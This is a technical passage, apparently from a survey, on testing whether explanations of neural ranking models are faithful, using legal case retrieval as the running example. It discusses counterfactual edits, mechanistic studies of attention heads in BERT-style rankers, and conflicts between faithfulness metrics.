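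Substitution introduces uncertainty because the change in score depends on both the text removed and the text added. Replacing the navigation device with "umbrella" might lower the score because the device mattered, or because umbrellas appear mostly in irrelevant cases. Trying several replacements, such as a jacket, a wallet and a bag of tools, would separate these explanations. An edit that doesn't change the ranking is also ambiguous, because Case A may have too large a lead for any single change to overcome. Recording scores as well as ranks would show these smaller effects.

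Sound edits are harder to write for legal text. *PROSE* (2026) includes instructions for reviewing edited Chinese criminal cases. The reviewer checks that the other material facts are unchanged, that the new facts satisfy the intended legal doctrine, and that the change is relatively minimal and fits naturally into the story. The edited case must also not contradict itself. In case A, the court may mention the navigation device again when it describes the confession and gives its reasons. If it does, changing only the highlighted sentence produces a judgment in which the thief takes an umbrella but confesses to taking a navigation device. Changing every mention fixes the contradiction, but the edit then extends beyond the highlight, so its effect can't be attributed to that sentence alone.

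### Why different edits can all succeed

Several unrelated edits may each lower a document's score by more than its lead over the next document. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate EXS, deleting either the window sentence or the object sentence from case A puts case B first, but deleting the confession does not.

The smallest deletion is therefore one sentence, either the window sentence or the object sentence. CREDENCE would try the window sentence first because it shares more words with the query. A user who requested only one explanation would see only that deletion and might conclude that the object sentence didn't matter. A highlight on the object sentence would also be correct, and the counterfactual that deletes the window sentence doesn't refute it.

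Which edit is smallest depends on how one measures size. Deleting one 40-word sentence is a smaller edit than changing a few words in two sentences if the unit is the sentence, but a much larger one if the unit is the word. Replacing "navigation device" with "umbrella" changes few words but may change the facts more than deleting a long procedural sentence. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which concerns challenges to automated decisions, calls the similarity measures behind "smallest" context-dependent and often contentious. It assumes that someone challenging a decision may use any change that would have reversed it. A larger edit can then be more useful than the smallest one if it shows that the decision robustly depends on something that should not have counted.

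The same applies to an audit of case A. If the auditor suspects that the ranker favours judgments from a certain court, she should change the name of the court, even if a shorter edit to the description of the theft would also change the case's rank. Features that have no effect alone may have one together, so the number of possible tests rises quickly with the number of suspect features, and ten features have 1,023 possible combinations.

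### Highlights that should change when the ranking does

An adversarial example is a text that is almost identical to the original but for which the model gives a different output. Unlike a typical counterfactual, it changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the spelling of a word. If replacing "navigation device" with "satnav" had moved case A below case B, the edited text would have been an adversarial example for the ranker.

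Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use such pairs to test explanations. They argue that when two similar texts get different outputs, the model's reasoning must have differed, so a faithful explanation should differ too. They rank the tokens of both texts by attribution, compare the orders with a version of Kendall's tau that can handle lists with different tokens, and convert the result into a distance:

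$$d=1-\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

Identical orders have a distance of 0, reversed orders 1 and unrelated orders about 0.5. A method's adversarial sensitivity is its average distance over all pairs.

They tested six methods on three classification datasets with BERT and a smaller relative. The edits replaced words with near-synonyms, misspelled words, or changed details such as names and numbers. To exclude borderline predictions, they kept only edited texts on which the model was at least 70% confident. These are the results for BERT on short film reviews, next to the ordinary deletion measure:

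| Method | Necessity by deletion | Adversarial sensitivity, near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 |

LIME and SHAP did well on both tests. Plain gradients beat gradient × input on deletion but did much worse on adversarial sensitivity. Manna and Sett found such disagreements between the tests throughout their experiments.

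Adversarial sensitivity can expose a method whose highlights stay the same whatever the model does, such as one that always marks the sentence with the most legal terms. But random attributions would have a distance of about 0.5, almost as high as that of integrated gradients and far above that of plain gradients, so a high value does not prove that a method is faithful. Manna and Sett present the test as necessary but not sufficient, and use it mainly to reject unfaithful methods.

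For rankings, a faithful rationale need not change whenever an edit changes the order. If case A leads case B by 0.01, a misspelling that lowers A's score by 0.02 reverses them, although the ranker may have processed both versions of A in nearly the same way. If it did, the highlights should stay almost unchanged. A ranking version of the test should therefore use only edits that change the score substantially.

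### Changing a decisive fact in a criminal case

The closest legal example of a fact-editing test comes from judgment prediction, in which a model predicts the outcome of a case from its facts. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, trained language models to write out four steps of reasoning and then predict the applicable statute, the charge and the sentence in Chinese criminal cases. In each of 500 test cases, collaborators with legal training changed one fact that should alter the outcome, such as the grade of an injury, the quantity of a drug or the amount of money involved. The test measured how often the cited statute, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law required.

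Kang and colleagues compared three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model. The original updated correctly at a rate of 0.43. Training on written examples of the four steps raised the rate to 0.61, and further training that rewarded correct predictions and consistent steps raised it to 0.83. A larger model had written the examples with the court's judgment in view. When the researchers let this larger model explain backwards from the outcome, the fully trained model reached only 0.60.

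Kang and colleagues take the 0.83 as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The result shows that the predictions usually depend on the edited facts, but not that they do so through the written reasoning, because the measure is based only on the outcome.

Suppose an editor reduces the quantity of a drug from 60 grams to 5. A model that shortens the defendant's sentence but attributes the change to a confession passes the test with an unfaithful explanation. Another model does not use quantities, so it gives the same sentence as before, and its explanation is that it applied the usual sentence for the charge. That explanation is accurate, but the model fails the test. Legally correct updating measures whether a model responds to facts as a competent lawyer would, so a more accurate model will tend to do better whatever explanation it gives. On the unedited test set, the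 three versions' charge predictions improved in the same order, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.57, 0.87 and 0.93. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures to update remain and that the larger model may have generated its reasons to fit the known outcome.

Testing a ranker is also difficult because the law rarely determines a case's position in a list. If the thief in case A had taken an umbrella instead, the judgment would still concern theft from a parked vehicle, and a good ranker might still place it first. A faithful explanation of why that ranker places case A above case B would leave the stolen object unmarked. The tester should therefore compare the highlight with the change in score, and leave it to a separate legal review to decide whether the score should have changed.

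## Comparing a rationale with the model's internal computation

Suppose the lawyer's query uses the word "theft", the system highlights "theft" in case A, and the highlight passes every test so far. Deleting the word lowers the score, deleting random words does not, and changing it to "loan" puts case B first. The ranker could still be using the word in several ways. It may count exact repeats of a query word, or weight the word by how rare it is. It may also interpret "theft" through the surrounding words, which make the passage resemble a description of a break-in. Replacing "theft" with "larceny" would not show which of these the ranker does, because "larceny" is both a different word and a rarer one.

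The answer affects whether the lawyer should search again with "larceny" and "stealing". Saha and colleagues note that post hoc explanations mainly address a model's output rather than its inner workings. Answering this question therefore requires other evidence.

### Fitting a ranking to retrieval axioms

One approach stays outside the model and checks whether its rankings follow known rules. Retrieval axioms are formal conditions that a sensible ranking function should meet. For example, if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of the query word should rank higher. Other axioms concern rare words, document length, related words and the distance between query words. Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, built a surrogate from 20 such rules:

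1. Take a ranker's top 1,000 documents for a query. Select every pair among the top 20 and a random 1% of the other pairs.
2. Apply each axiom to each pair. Record 1 if it prefers the first document, −1 if it prefers the second, and 0 if it has no preference.
3. Train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the ranker's order from these 20 numbers.
4. Measure how many held-out pairs the forest puts in the ranker's order.

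Real documents rarely have exactly the same length, so Völske and colleagues counted lengths within 10% of each other as equal.

Fidelity here is the share of document pairs in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. Every ranker reached at least 0.54 in every setting. In a list of ten documents, 0.54 means only about 24 of the 45 pairs are right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. When Völske and colleagues shuffled the rankings, fidelity stayed below 0.52, so 0.54 probably reflects some real regularity, but not enough to serve as an explanation.

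Using a separate forest for each query usually gave the best results. With this setup, three neural rankers that predate BERT reached 0.67 to 0.72 on the Robust04 news collection. On MS MARCO, two BERT rankers reached 0.61 and 0.59. BM25 reached only 0.64 there, so the axioms as implemented cannot reconstruct even a known formula, and the low figures for BERT do not show that it ranks by unknown principles. One reason is that the axioms' conditions are seldom met. On Robust04, only about 7% of document pairs were close enough in length for the term-frequency axioms to apply.

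Völske and colleagues then added axioms that ordered document pairs as other classical formulas would. Fidelity rose above 99% for the classical rankers but only moderately for the neural ones, which suggests that the neural rankers also use something the classical formulas lack. Fidelity was also much higher for pairs with a large score gap than for near-ties, where a lawyer is most likely to ask why one case outranks another.

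Explanations of BM25 can also be checked against its known scoring formula. BM25 ignores the distance between query words, yet an axiom that rewards query words for being close together was among the three most important for BM25 at every size of score gap. Documents with all the query words close together must contain all of them, which BM25 does reward. Anyone who read the surrogate as a description of BM25's computation would wrongly conclude that BM25 rewards closeness. Völske and colleagues warn that the fit can be "somewhat incidental" to the ranker's own criteria.

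### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers have to change a ranker's computation to find out what it computes. A BERT-style ranker is a stack of layers, and in each layer several attention heads move information between tokens before a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector. The heads and the network add their outputs to a running vector for each token, which later layers use. Researchers number heads by layer and by position within the layer, starting from zero, so head 4.9 is the tenth head in the fifth layer.

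Probing, a common alternative, trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as word frequency, from these vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property, but the ranker may not use it.

Ablation applies a deletion test to a part of the model, such as an attention head. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, or with its average over many documents, and scores the document again. As with deleted text, the zeros may be unlike the inputs the later layers received in training, and another head may supply the same information.

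Activation patching substitutes instead of deleting. It uses two nearly identical documents, such as case A with "theft" added at the end and case A with the filler word "a" added there:

1. Score the version with "theft" and store the output of every head.
2. Score the version with the filler.
3. Score the filler version again, but replace one head's output with the stored one.
4. Compute how much of the difference this restores:

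$$\text{restored share}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{theft}}-s_{\text{filler}}}$$

If the versions score 0.86 and 0.80 and the patched run scores 0.83, this head restores half the difference. The researcher repeats step 3 for every head. The shares may not add up to 1, because heads affect one another.

### Heads that detect repeated words

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, applied this method to TAS-B, a bi-encoder with six layers of 12 attention heads each. They added one query word to the end of each document. From about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, they kept the 100 for which this addition changed document scores most on average.

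Four of the 72 heads stood out: 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Patching them in restored more than the full score difference, and ablating them with either zeros or averages significantly reduced performance. At the added word, heads 0.9 and 1.6 attended mainly to other occurrences of the same word in the document, so Chen and colleagues call them duplicate-token heads. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 did not show this pattern, and Chen and colleagues hypothesize that they may combine the signal from the earlier heads with information from the rest of the document.

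A bi-encoder processes the document without the query, so these attention heads cannot be matching "theft" in the judgment with "theft" in the lawyer's query. They detect that the judgment repeats the word, and the model compares the judgment with the query later. Labelling the highlighted word "matches your query" would describe the outcome correctly but not what these heads do.

The experiments also show that a word can affect the score through other positions in the text. When Chen and colleagues added the word at the end, patching the vectors of its earlier occurrences also restored part of the score difference. When they added it at the start, the effect was entirely at the added word. The last "theft" highlighted in case A could therefore affect the score partly through the first "theft".

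The four heads mattered for the top 10% of documents per query and hardly at all for the bottom 10%. When Chen and colleagues replaced query words with filler instead of adding query words, no head stood out. So the result describes how TAS-B responds to an extra occurrence of a query word in a document that already looks relevant. Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, reproduced key experiments and extended them to Spanish and Chinese and to document length. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) also reports a group of heads that encode another axiom.

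### A BM25-like computation in a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder can compare the query and document directly. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied one based on MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They used path patching to find which heads pass information to which others. This method patches one head's output, recomputes only the component that receives it, and holds all other components at their original values.

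Lu and colleagues made pairs of documents by adding either a query word, such as "Quebec", or a related word, such as "Toronto". Working backwards from the score, they found three groups of heads, listed here in the order in which the model uses them:

- Thirteen matching heads in layers 0 to 8 attend strongly to identical tokens and weakly to related ones. Their attention correlated with the similarity of the tokens at 0.50 on average, compared with 0.13 for other heads.
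- Heads 8.10 and 9.11 spread information about matches for the rarest query words across all the query tokens.
- Four heads in layer 10 carry the result from the query tokens to the output token, a special token whose final vector determines the score. Three attend more to rarer query words, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.88, and the fourth mostly covers common ones.

The same attention heads mattered for "Quebec" and "Toronto", and the two sets of patching results had a correlation of 0.9996. Lu and colleagues conclude that the ranker treats exact and semantic matches similarly. It does seem to use the same heads for both, but to give exact matches more weight. Documents with the added query word scored 5.1 on average and those with the related word scored −2.0, although Lu and colleagues built both sets from the same original documents.

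Lu and colleagues then replaced the output of all 13 matching heads with averages. The mean scores fell to −4.4 and −4.6, so almost all of the difference between the two sets disappeared. This is good evidence that the heads matter for matching. But they do not report ablating 13 other heads as a control, so some of the fall could come from disabling that many heads at once.

The weight for rare words comes from the embedding matrix, the table that gives each vocabulary token its starting vector. Lu and colleagues broke this matrix down into patterns that each assign one number to every token. In the strongest pattern, that number correlated with the word's idf at −0.71. To test whether the ranker uses it, they wrote documents that repeat a single query word, such as "computer computer computer", and edited the number for that word. Making the word look rarer raised the document's score,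 and making it look more common lowered it, except for small reversals at some settings. This shows a causal effect, but only in documents unlike real ones.

To test the whole account, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the cross-encoder's scores:

$$\hat{s}(q,d)=\sum_i\big(a_i r_i+b_i m_i+c_i r_i m_i\big)$$

Here rᵢ is the rarity value of query token i from the embedding matrix, and mᵢ is a weighted sum of the token's attention to the document across the 13 matching heads. The head weights and the other coefficients come from the fit. The product rᵢmᵢ corresponds to BM25's multiplication of idf by term frequency. On held-out documents for short MS MARCO queries, the fitted formula's correlation with the cross-encoder's scores was 0.82, compared with 0.42 for BM25. Over 12 other datasets, the median correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

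The comparison with BM25 favors the formula because Lu and colleagues fitted many coefficients to the cross-encoder's scores and used quantities from inside it, whereas BM25 has only two constants to adjust. A correlation of 0.84 also leaves about 29% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.84²). They mention the feed-forward networks, which they did not study, as one possible source of this variance, and say the ranker may also implement other formulas based on similar principles. Their interventions are therefore stronger evidence for the components than the regression is for the exact formula.

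In the BM25-like account of this ranker, "theft" can contribute as an exact match and, more weakly, as a word related to "stole". The rarity of the matched query word then affects how much the match counts.

### Three cross-encoders in and out of domain

Lu and colleagues examined only a MiniLM ranker with 33 million parameters. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) compared it with two versions of MonoBERT, the design that Nogueira and Cho introduced. MonoBERT-base has 12 layers, like MiniLM, while MonoBERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. They tested the models in-domain on 226 web queries with detailed relevance labels, and out-of-domain on six collections covering topics such as finance, medicine and news.

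Earlier researchers proposed that BERT rankers work in stages. According to Vast and colleagues' summary, Zhan and colleagues held that MonoBERT first processes the query and document separately, then compares them, and finally combines the results. Jiang and colleagues found that the output token collects relevance information only in the last layers. Qiao and colleagues, by contrast, emphasised direct matches between query words and document words. Lu and colleagues suggest that each view is right for different layers, since the matching heads they identify come early and the query tokens collect the results later.

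Vast and colleagues divided the input into the query, the document, the output token and two separator tokens, and traced information between these parts in three ways:

- **Neuron attributions** apply integrated gradients to heads and feed-forward neurons. Vast and colleagues explained the difference between the scores of a relevant and a non-relevant passage, so these are pairwise explanations of the model's components.
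- **An information bottleneck** learns to block as many transfers between the parts as possible while preserving the predictions. With the learned blocks in place, MiniLM's NDCG on one test set fell from 0.74 to 0.71. No drop was statistically significant for any model.
- **Ablations** set the attention weights for one kind of transfer to zero, from the first layer up to a chosen layer.

All three models showed a similar sequence. In early and middle layers, information moved within the query, within the document and between them at the same time, which contradicts the idea of a separate first stage. Later, the important transfers went to the query tokens, in layers 8 and 9 of MiniLM and layers 9 and 10 of MonoBERT-base. Information reached the output token in the last few layers, mainly from the query tokens in MiniLM and from both query and document in the MonoBERT models.

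When Vast and colleagues blocked all transfers to the output token, ranking quality held up until the blocking extended into the last few layers, especially in the two 12-layer models. The late transfers are therefore enough for a good ranking, but information may also reach the output token earlier. This apparently happens in MonoBERT-base. When they applied the model's final scoring step to the output token after each layer, the result was close to the final prediction from about layer 3. They caution that this step was not trained to work on intermediate vectors.

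Heads also differed in what they matched. In MiniLM, heads 4.9 and 7.9 focused on identical words when the passage was relevant, while the later head 9.2 focused on different words. The other models also matched exact words in earlier layers and meanings in later ones. "Theft" could therefore affect the score through an exact match in one layer and through words with related meanings in another.

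The two clearest matching heads in MonoBERT-large distinguished relevant passages from random ones, but they no longer stood out when the non-relevant passages had been retrieved by a search system and shared many words with the query. Case B might be such a passage, since it also describes a broken car window and a theft.

Eight of the ten MiniLM heads with the highest attributions were among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues had found by path patching. Ten heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would include about one of those 13. The two methods therefore largely agree on which heads matter most.

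### Signals of non-relevance

Vast and colleagues also suggest that MiniLM relies on signs that a passage is not relevant. The idea came from an ablation in which they blocked every transfer to the output token except the one from itself, in every layer, and MiniLM still kept about 80% of its ranking quality.

Vast and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation leaks information. Attention weights sum to 1, and the ablation sets the blocked weights to zero only after the model has computed all of them. Suppose the output token gives itself a weight of 0.4 when it attends strongly to a passage and 0.9 when it attends weakly. Setting the other weights to zero leaves that 0.4 or 0.9 unchanged, so it still depends on the passage.

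Vast and colleagues therefore set this remaining weight by hand, using one query and one unrelated document. As the weight rose from 0 to 1, MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance also rose, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, whose curve also changed direction, and 0.14 for MonoBERT-large. They infer that MiniLM becomes more confident when it takes in less from the query and document. But this is a single example, and blocking all other attention takes the model far from its normal operation.

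In MiniLM, attention heads 3.8, 9.9, 9.10 and 10.11 attended more between query and document when the passage was not relevant, on both in-domain and out-of-domain data. Vast and colleagues say they do not yet understand what these heads do. Attention patterns alone cannot show that the model's score depends on these heads.

At first sight, this conflicts with the BM25-like account, in which matches add to the score. But a ranker can produce the same scores by subtracting for whatever is missing. Take a query with two words, "dashcam" with a weight of 7.6 and "stole" with 1.6, and a judgment that contains only "stole". Adding up the matches gives 1.6. Starting from the full 9.2 and subtracting 7.6 for the missing "dashcam" also gives 1.6. In general,

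$$\sum_{\text{matched}}w_t=\sum_{\text{all}}w_t-\sum_{\text{missing}}w_t$$

The regression by Lu and colleagues cannot distinguish a ranker that adds to the score for matching query words from one that subtracts for missing words, because it predicts only the final score. Their patching pairs cannot distinguish them either, since adding a query word raises the score in both rankers. The importance of the matching heads is not evidence against subtraction, because a ranker that subtracts also needs those heads to determine which words are missing.

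None of the four heads above is among the 19 that Lu and colleagues named, possibly because their patching experiments added matching words, which favours heads that respond to matches. The four heads could account for part of the variance that the linear formula missed. If they do, ablating them should raise the scores of non-relevant passages more than those of relevant ones. The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of MiniLM's scores, but how the model computes them remains open until someone runs this test.

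### What a highlight can show

A highlight marks a place in the document, but much of this computation has no place there:

| Part of the computation | What a highlight in case A shows |
|---|---|
| Match between a query word and a document word | The document word, but not its partner in the query or whether the match is exact |
| Weight for rare words | Nothing, since the weight comes from the embedding matrix |
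| Smaller effect of each repeat | At most, a lower value for repeated words |
| Effect of document length | Nothing |
| Collection of evidence in the query tokens | Nothing |
| Penalty for a missing match | Nothing, since there is no text to mark |

In the experiment on rare words, for example, Lu and colleagues changed a document's score without changing the text of the document or the query. A highlight on the same word would have been equally correct before and after the change, and would not have shown why the score changed.

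A penalty for missing matches would matter most to the lawyer. If the driving-recorder judgment ranks low because the ranker found no match for "dashcam", highlighting words in that judgment cannot show the reason. A more informative display would link each highlighted word to the query word it matches and list the query words without a match. Users without access to the model can test a suspected missing match by adding the query word to the judgment, as Chandna and Sen did.

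### Testing the internal explanations

Attributions to a model's components can be as misleading as attributions to words. In both MonoBERT models, the neuron attributions marked some transfers to the separator tokens as important. But the feed-forward neurons at those positions mattered little, and the ablations suggested that the separators carry little or no relevance information. Vast and colleagues conclude that the separators probably just absorb attention that would otherwise go elsewhere, and that their attribution method does not always identify the components that matter for relevance. The bottleneck was also hard to train for MonoBERT-large. Vast and colleagues rely mainly on findings supported by several methods.

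Auditors who identify certain attention heads as the mechanism should ablate them, compare the result with ablating the same number of random heads, and repeat the test on new queries. They must also consider backup components, because Vast and colleagues suspect that the MonoBERT models have learned several ways of doing the same thing, so disabling one may change little.

### From web passages to court judgments

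TAS-B, MiniLM and MonoBERT are small models trained on short web queries and passages. Lu and colleagues tested the linear formula only on queries of up to 22 tokens. Vast and colleagues excluded one news collection because its queries are whole documents, much like the lawyer's. None of their collections contains court judgments.

Mechanisms can also change with the domain. In the MonoBERT models, the most important components varied considerably among the out-of-domain collections, while those in MiniLM were more stable. Vast and colleagues found signs that the models rely more on exact matches in unfamiliar domains. A ranker trained on web searches may therefore depend heavily on shared wording when a law firm applies it to judgments. The firm can check this by replacing "theft" with several synonyms and seeing whether the ranking changes.

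The MiniLM account may not apply to large language models used as rerankers, so these need separate study. Tanya Chowdhury, Nijasure and Allan (2025) probed language models trained to rank passages. They found that the models' activations encoded how many of the query's words a passage contains, but they found no linear encoding of BM25 scores. The models could still compute something like BM25 in another form.

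## Deciding what to believe when tests disagree

Suppose a vendor deletes the highlighted text from case A and finds that method X produces better highlights than method Y. A consultant keeps only the highlighted text and finds the reverse. Both may have run their tests correctly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts arise because the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation can be accurate only if it has a definite meaning, and a highlight alone does not. It may mean that the score depends on the highlighted text, or that the highlighted text is enough to produce the score.

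### Three tests with three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests can conflict with a model that has four inputs and scores 20 when all are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations on necessity, the sufficiency gap and infidelity, which is the average squared difference between each input's attribution and the drop when that input alone is removed:

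| Inputs rated highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Necessity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The attributions in the top row equal the drops in score from removing each of the four inputs alone, so that explanation's infidelity is zero. Inputs 1 and 2 get a high score only with at least one of the other two. They score 19 with input 3 and 18 with input 4, but only 1 by themselves. This is why the sufficiency gap for inputs 1 and 2 is large and why removing inputs 3 and 4 together lowers the score the most. The model is otherwise ordinary, since adding an input never lowers its score.

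According to Shanklin and colleagues, tests of this kind differ in which edited inputs they compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. For a ranker, the edited inputs depend on the replacement text and on which documents and queries the tester includes. The response can be a score or a rank. Any of these choices can change which explanation scores best.

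### Two methods that swap places

In a constructed example, a tester takes the top case for each of two queries and deletes the text that each method highlighted. For the theft query, the top case leads the next by 0.30. For a burglary query, the next three cases are only 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 behind.

| Effect of deleting the highlights | Theft query | Burglary query | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X, score drop | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.145 |
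| Method Y, score drop | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Method X, places lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method Y, places lost | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Method X causes the larger average drop in score, but method Y causes the larger average drop in rank. This reversal cannot happen with a single edited document, because a larger drop in its score never moves it down fewer places. It happens here because the averages combine documents with different score leads over the documents ranked below them. If the tester instead counts how often each method causes the larger score drop, the methods tie with one query each.

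The score is the better measure of what the ranker responds to, and the rank is the better measure of whether the highlighted text changed what the lawyer saw. The table also shows why reporting only an average is not enough, since Method X's advantage comes entirely from one query.

### LIME variants on a ranker with known contributions

One way to settle a disagreement between tests is to explain a ranker whose workings are known. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues used a neural ranking GAM (generalised additive model). This model passes each numeric feature through its own small network and adds up the networks' outputs, so each feature's contribution to the score can be read directly. They trained it on 100 features from a Yahoo search dataset and explained the documents it ranked second and tenth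 for 20 queries.

One study compared LIRME, EXS, LIME and KernelSHAP with four new LIME variants. LIRME and EXS, as adapted to numeric features, record only whether an edited copy keeps a feature in the same quarter of its range. The new variants use the actual values and differ in how they generate copies. For example, one adds random noise, and another spreads the copies evenly over each feature's range.

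Their main measure, Overlap, compares an explanation's top features with the true top features at every cutoff from 1 to 100. These are some of the results:

| Method | Rank 2, 500 copies | Rank 2, 5,000 copies | Rank 10, 500 copies | Rank 10, 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.23 | 2.31 |
| Random noise | 2.36 | 2.44 | 2.21 | 2.31 |
| LIRME | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
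| EXS, score-based | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Random scores | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

The scale does not fit the published formula, which would give about 50 for random scores, so only the comparisons are informative. LIRME, EXS and KernelSHAP were barely better than random, even though a sum without interactions should be easy to explain. More copies slightly improved the two new variants in the table but hardly improved the older methods.

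Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues write that explanations were mostly more faithful at rank 10, but their Overlap figures show the opposite for three of the four new variants, including both in the table. The researchers attribute the effect of rank to lopsided samples. Like the top-k binary version of EXS, the new variants label each copy 1 or 0. Near the top or bottom of a list, nearly all the copies can get the same label. If only 10 of 500 copies are labelled 1, the linear model has little to learn from. Adding copies with the rarer label helped only slightly.

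The other measure, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to the top of the feature list. On this measure, most methods scored between 0.18 and 0.24, and a random baseline scored between 0.19 and 0.22. The new variants' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from features further down the list, which a short highlight would omit.

Even when the correct answer is known, it is correct only for a particular question. For example, an explanation that gives zero to a feature whose effect has levelled off would fail this test but still describe the ranker's local behaviour correctly.

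### When the best method depends on the measure

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström, in *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, show how much the choice of measure matters on real data. They explained LambdaMART rankers on three collections, using about 100 queries from each. Their comparison included local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature at a time with other values from the data and averages the change in score. The best method on each measure was:

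| Measure | MQ2008 | Web10K | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with features on the trees' decision paths | SHAP | LPI | LPI |
| Large effect when top features are replaced | SHAP | LPI | LIME |
| Small effect when bottom features are replaced | LPI | LPI | LPI |
| Infidelity | EXS, rank-based | LIRME | EXS, rank-based |
| "Fidelity" | Random | LIRME | Random |

The random wins are probably a mistake in the scoring. The study defines "Fidelity" as a squared error but treats larger values as better. If smaller errors are better, random scores come last on both collections. LPI's success on the third measure is also less impressive than it looks, because LPI and the test both replace feature values and record the change in score, which gives LPI an advantage.

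The study also checked whether each method's top features stayed the same as the number of copies grew. For several methods, they stabilized by 3,000 to 5,000 copies. This is a reasonable way to choose a sample size, but the top features can be stable and still be wrong.

### Comparing rankers by their rationales

So far, the tests compare explanation methods on one ranker. Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, did the reverse, applying one explanation method to several rankers. The method hides parts of a document and selects those whose removal changes the score most. They used two measures:

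- **Mean rank correlation (MRC)** replaces every document on the list with its rationale, ranks the list again and computes the correlation with the original order. It is a sufficiency test for a whole list.
- **Mean explanation relevance (MER)** is the average similarity between each rationale and the closest passage that people had judged relevant.

The tests used 54 queries on MS MARCO passages, which average 3.4 sentences, and on full documents, which average 55.7. ColBERT and TCT-ColBERT encode the query and document separately, and MonoT5 and MonoElectra are cross-encoders. These are the results for the top ten:

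| Ranker | MRC, passages, one sentence | MRC, passages, six five-word windows | MRC, documents, one sentence | MER, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| ColBERT | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| MonoT5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| MonoElectra | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Sentences preserved the order better than word windows for every ranker. Length doesn't explain this, because six windows contain up to 30 words and an average sentence in these passages has about 19. Pandian and colleagues suggest that sentences keep more information and that neural rankers score well-formed text higher. The explanation method may also choose sentences more reliably, since it has only three or four to choose from.

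The paper concludes that more complex models mostly have less consistent rationales. The table supports this only for word windows. With single sentences, ColBERT and MonoElectra did better than BM25 on passages, and all four neural rankers did better than BM25 on documents. The rankers also differ in design and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. A safer conclusion is that the most accurate ranker did not always have the most consistent rationales.

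A high MRC doesn't show that the rationales are faithful. The study has no random rationales for comparison, and a random choice from a three-sentence passage would often include the best sentence. Adding more sentences also raised MRC, as it would in any sufficiency test. A low MRC is just as hard to interpret, because the explanation method may have chosen the wrong sentence, or the ranker may use evidence from several sentences, so that even the right single sentence isn't enough.

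MER measures agreement with people, which is evidence of plausibility. It also gives a score of zero to every rationale from a non-relevant document, so a ranker can improve its MER just by retrieving more relevant documents.

### Proofs that attributions can fail

Some researchers doubt that better testing can make these methods reliable. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that certain attributions can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model behaves. The proof covers methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that are both complete (the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline) and linear (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions).

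For example, two models might each take one input and output 0 at its baseline value of 0 and 1 at its actual value of 2. Completeness requires the input's attribution to be 1 in both models. But the first model's output could rise steadily to 1, while the second's rises to 3 and is falling when the input reaches 2. A slightly larger input would then raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

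The theorem requires continuous inputs, a baseline outside the neighbourhood whose behaviour is in question, and a class of possible models rich enough to contain such pairs. Neural networks easily meet the last condition. Integrated gradients on token vectors can meet the other two, but keeping or deleting whole sentences is not a continuous change, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values for sentences. The theorem also shows that the method can fail, but doesn't show how often it fails on trained rankers.

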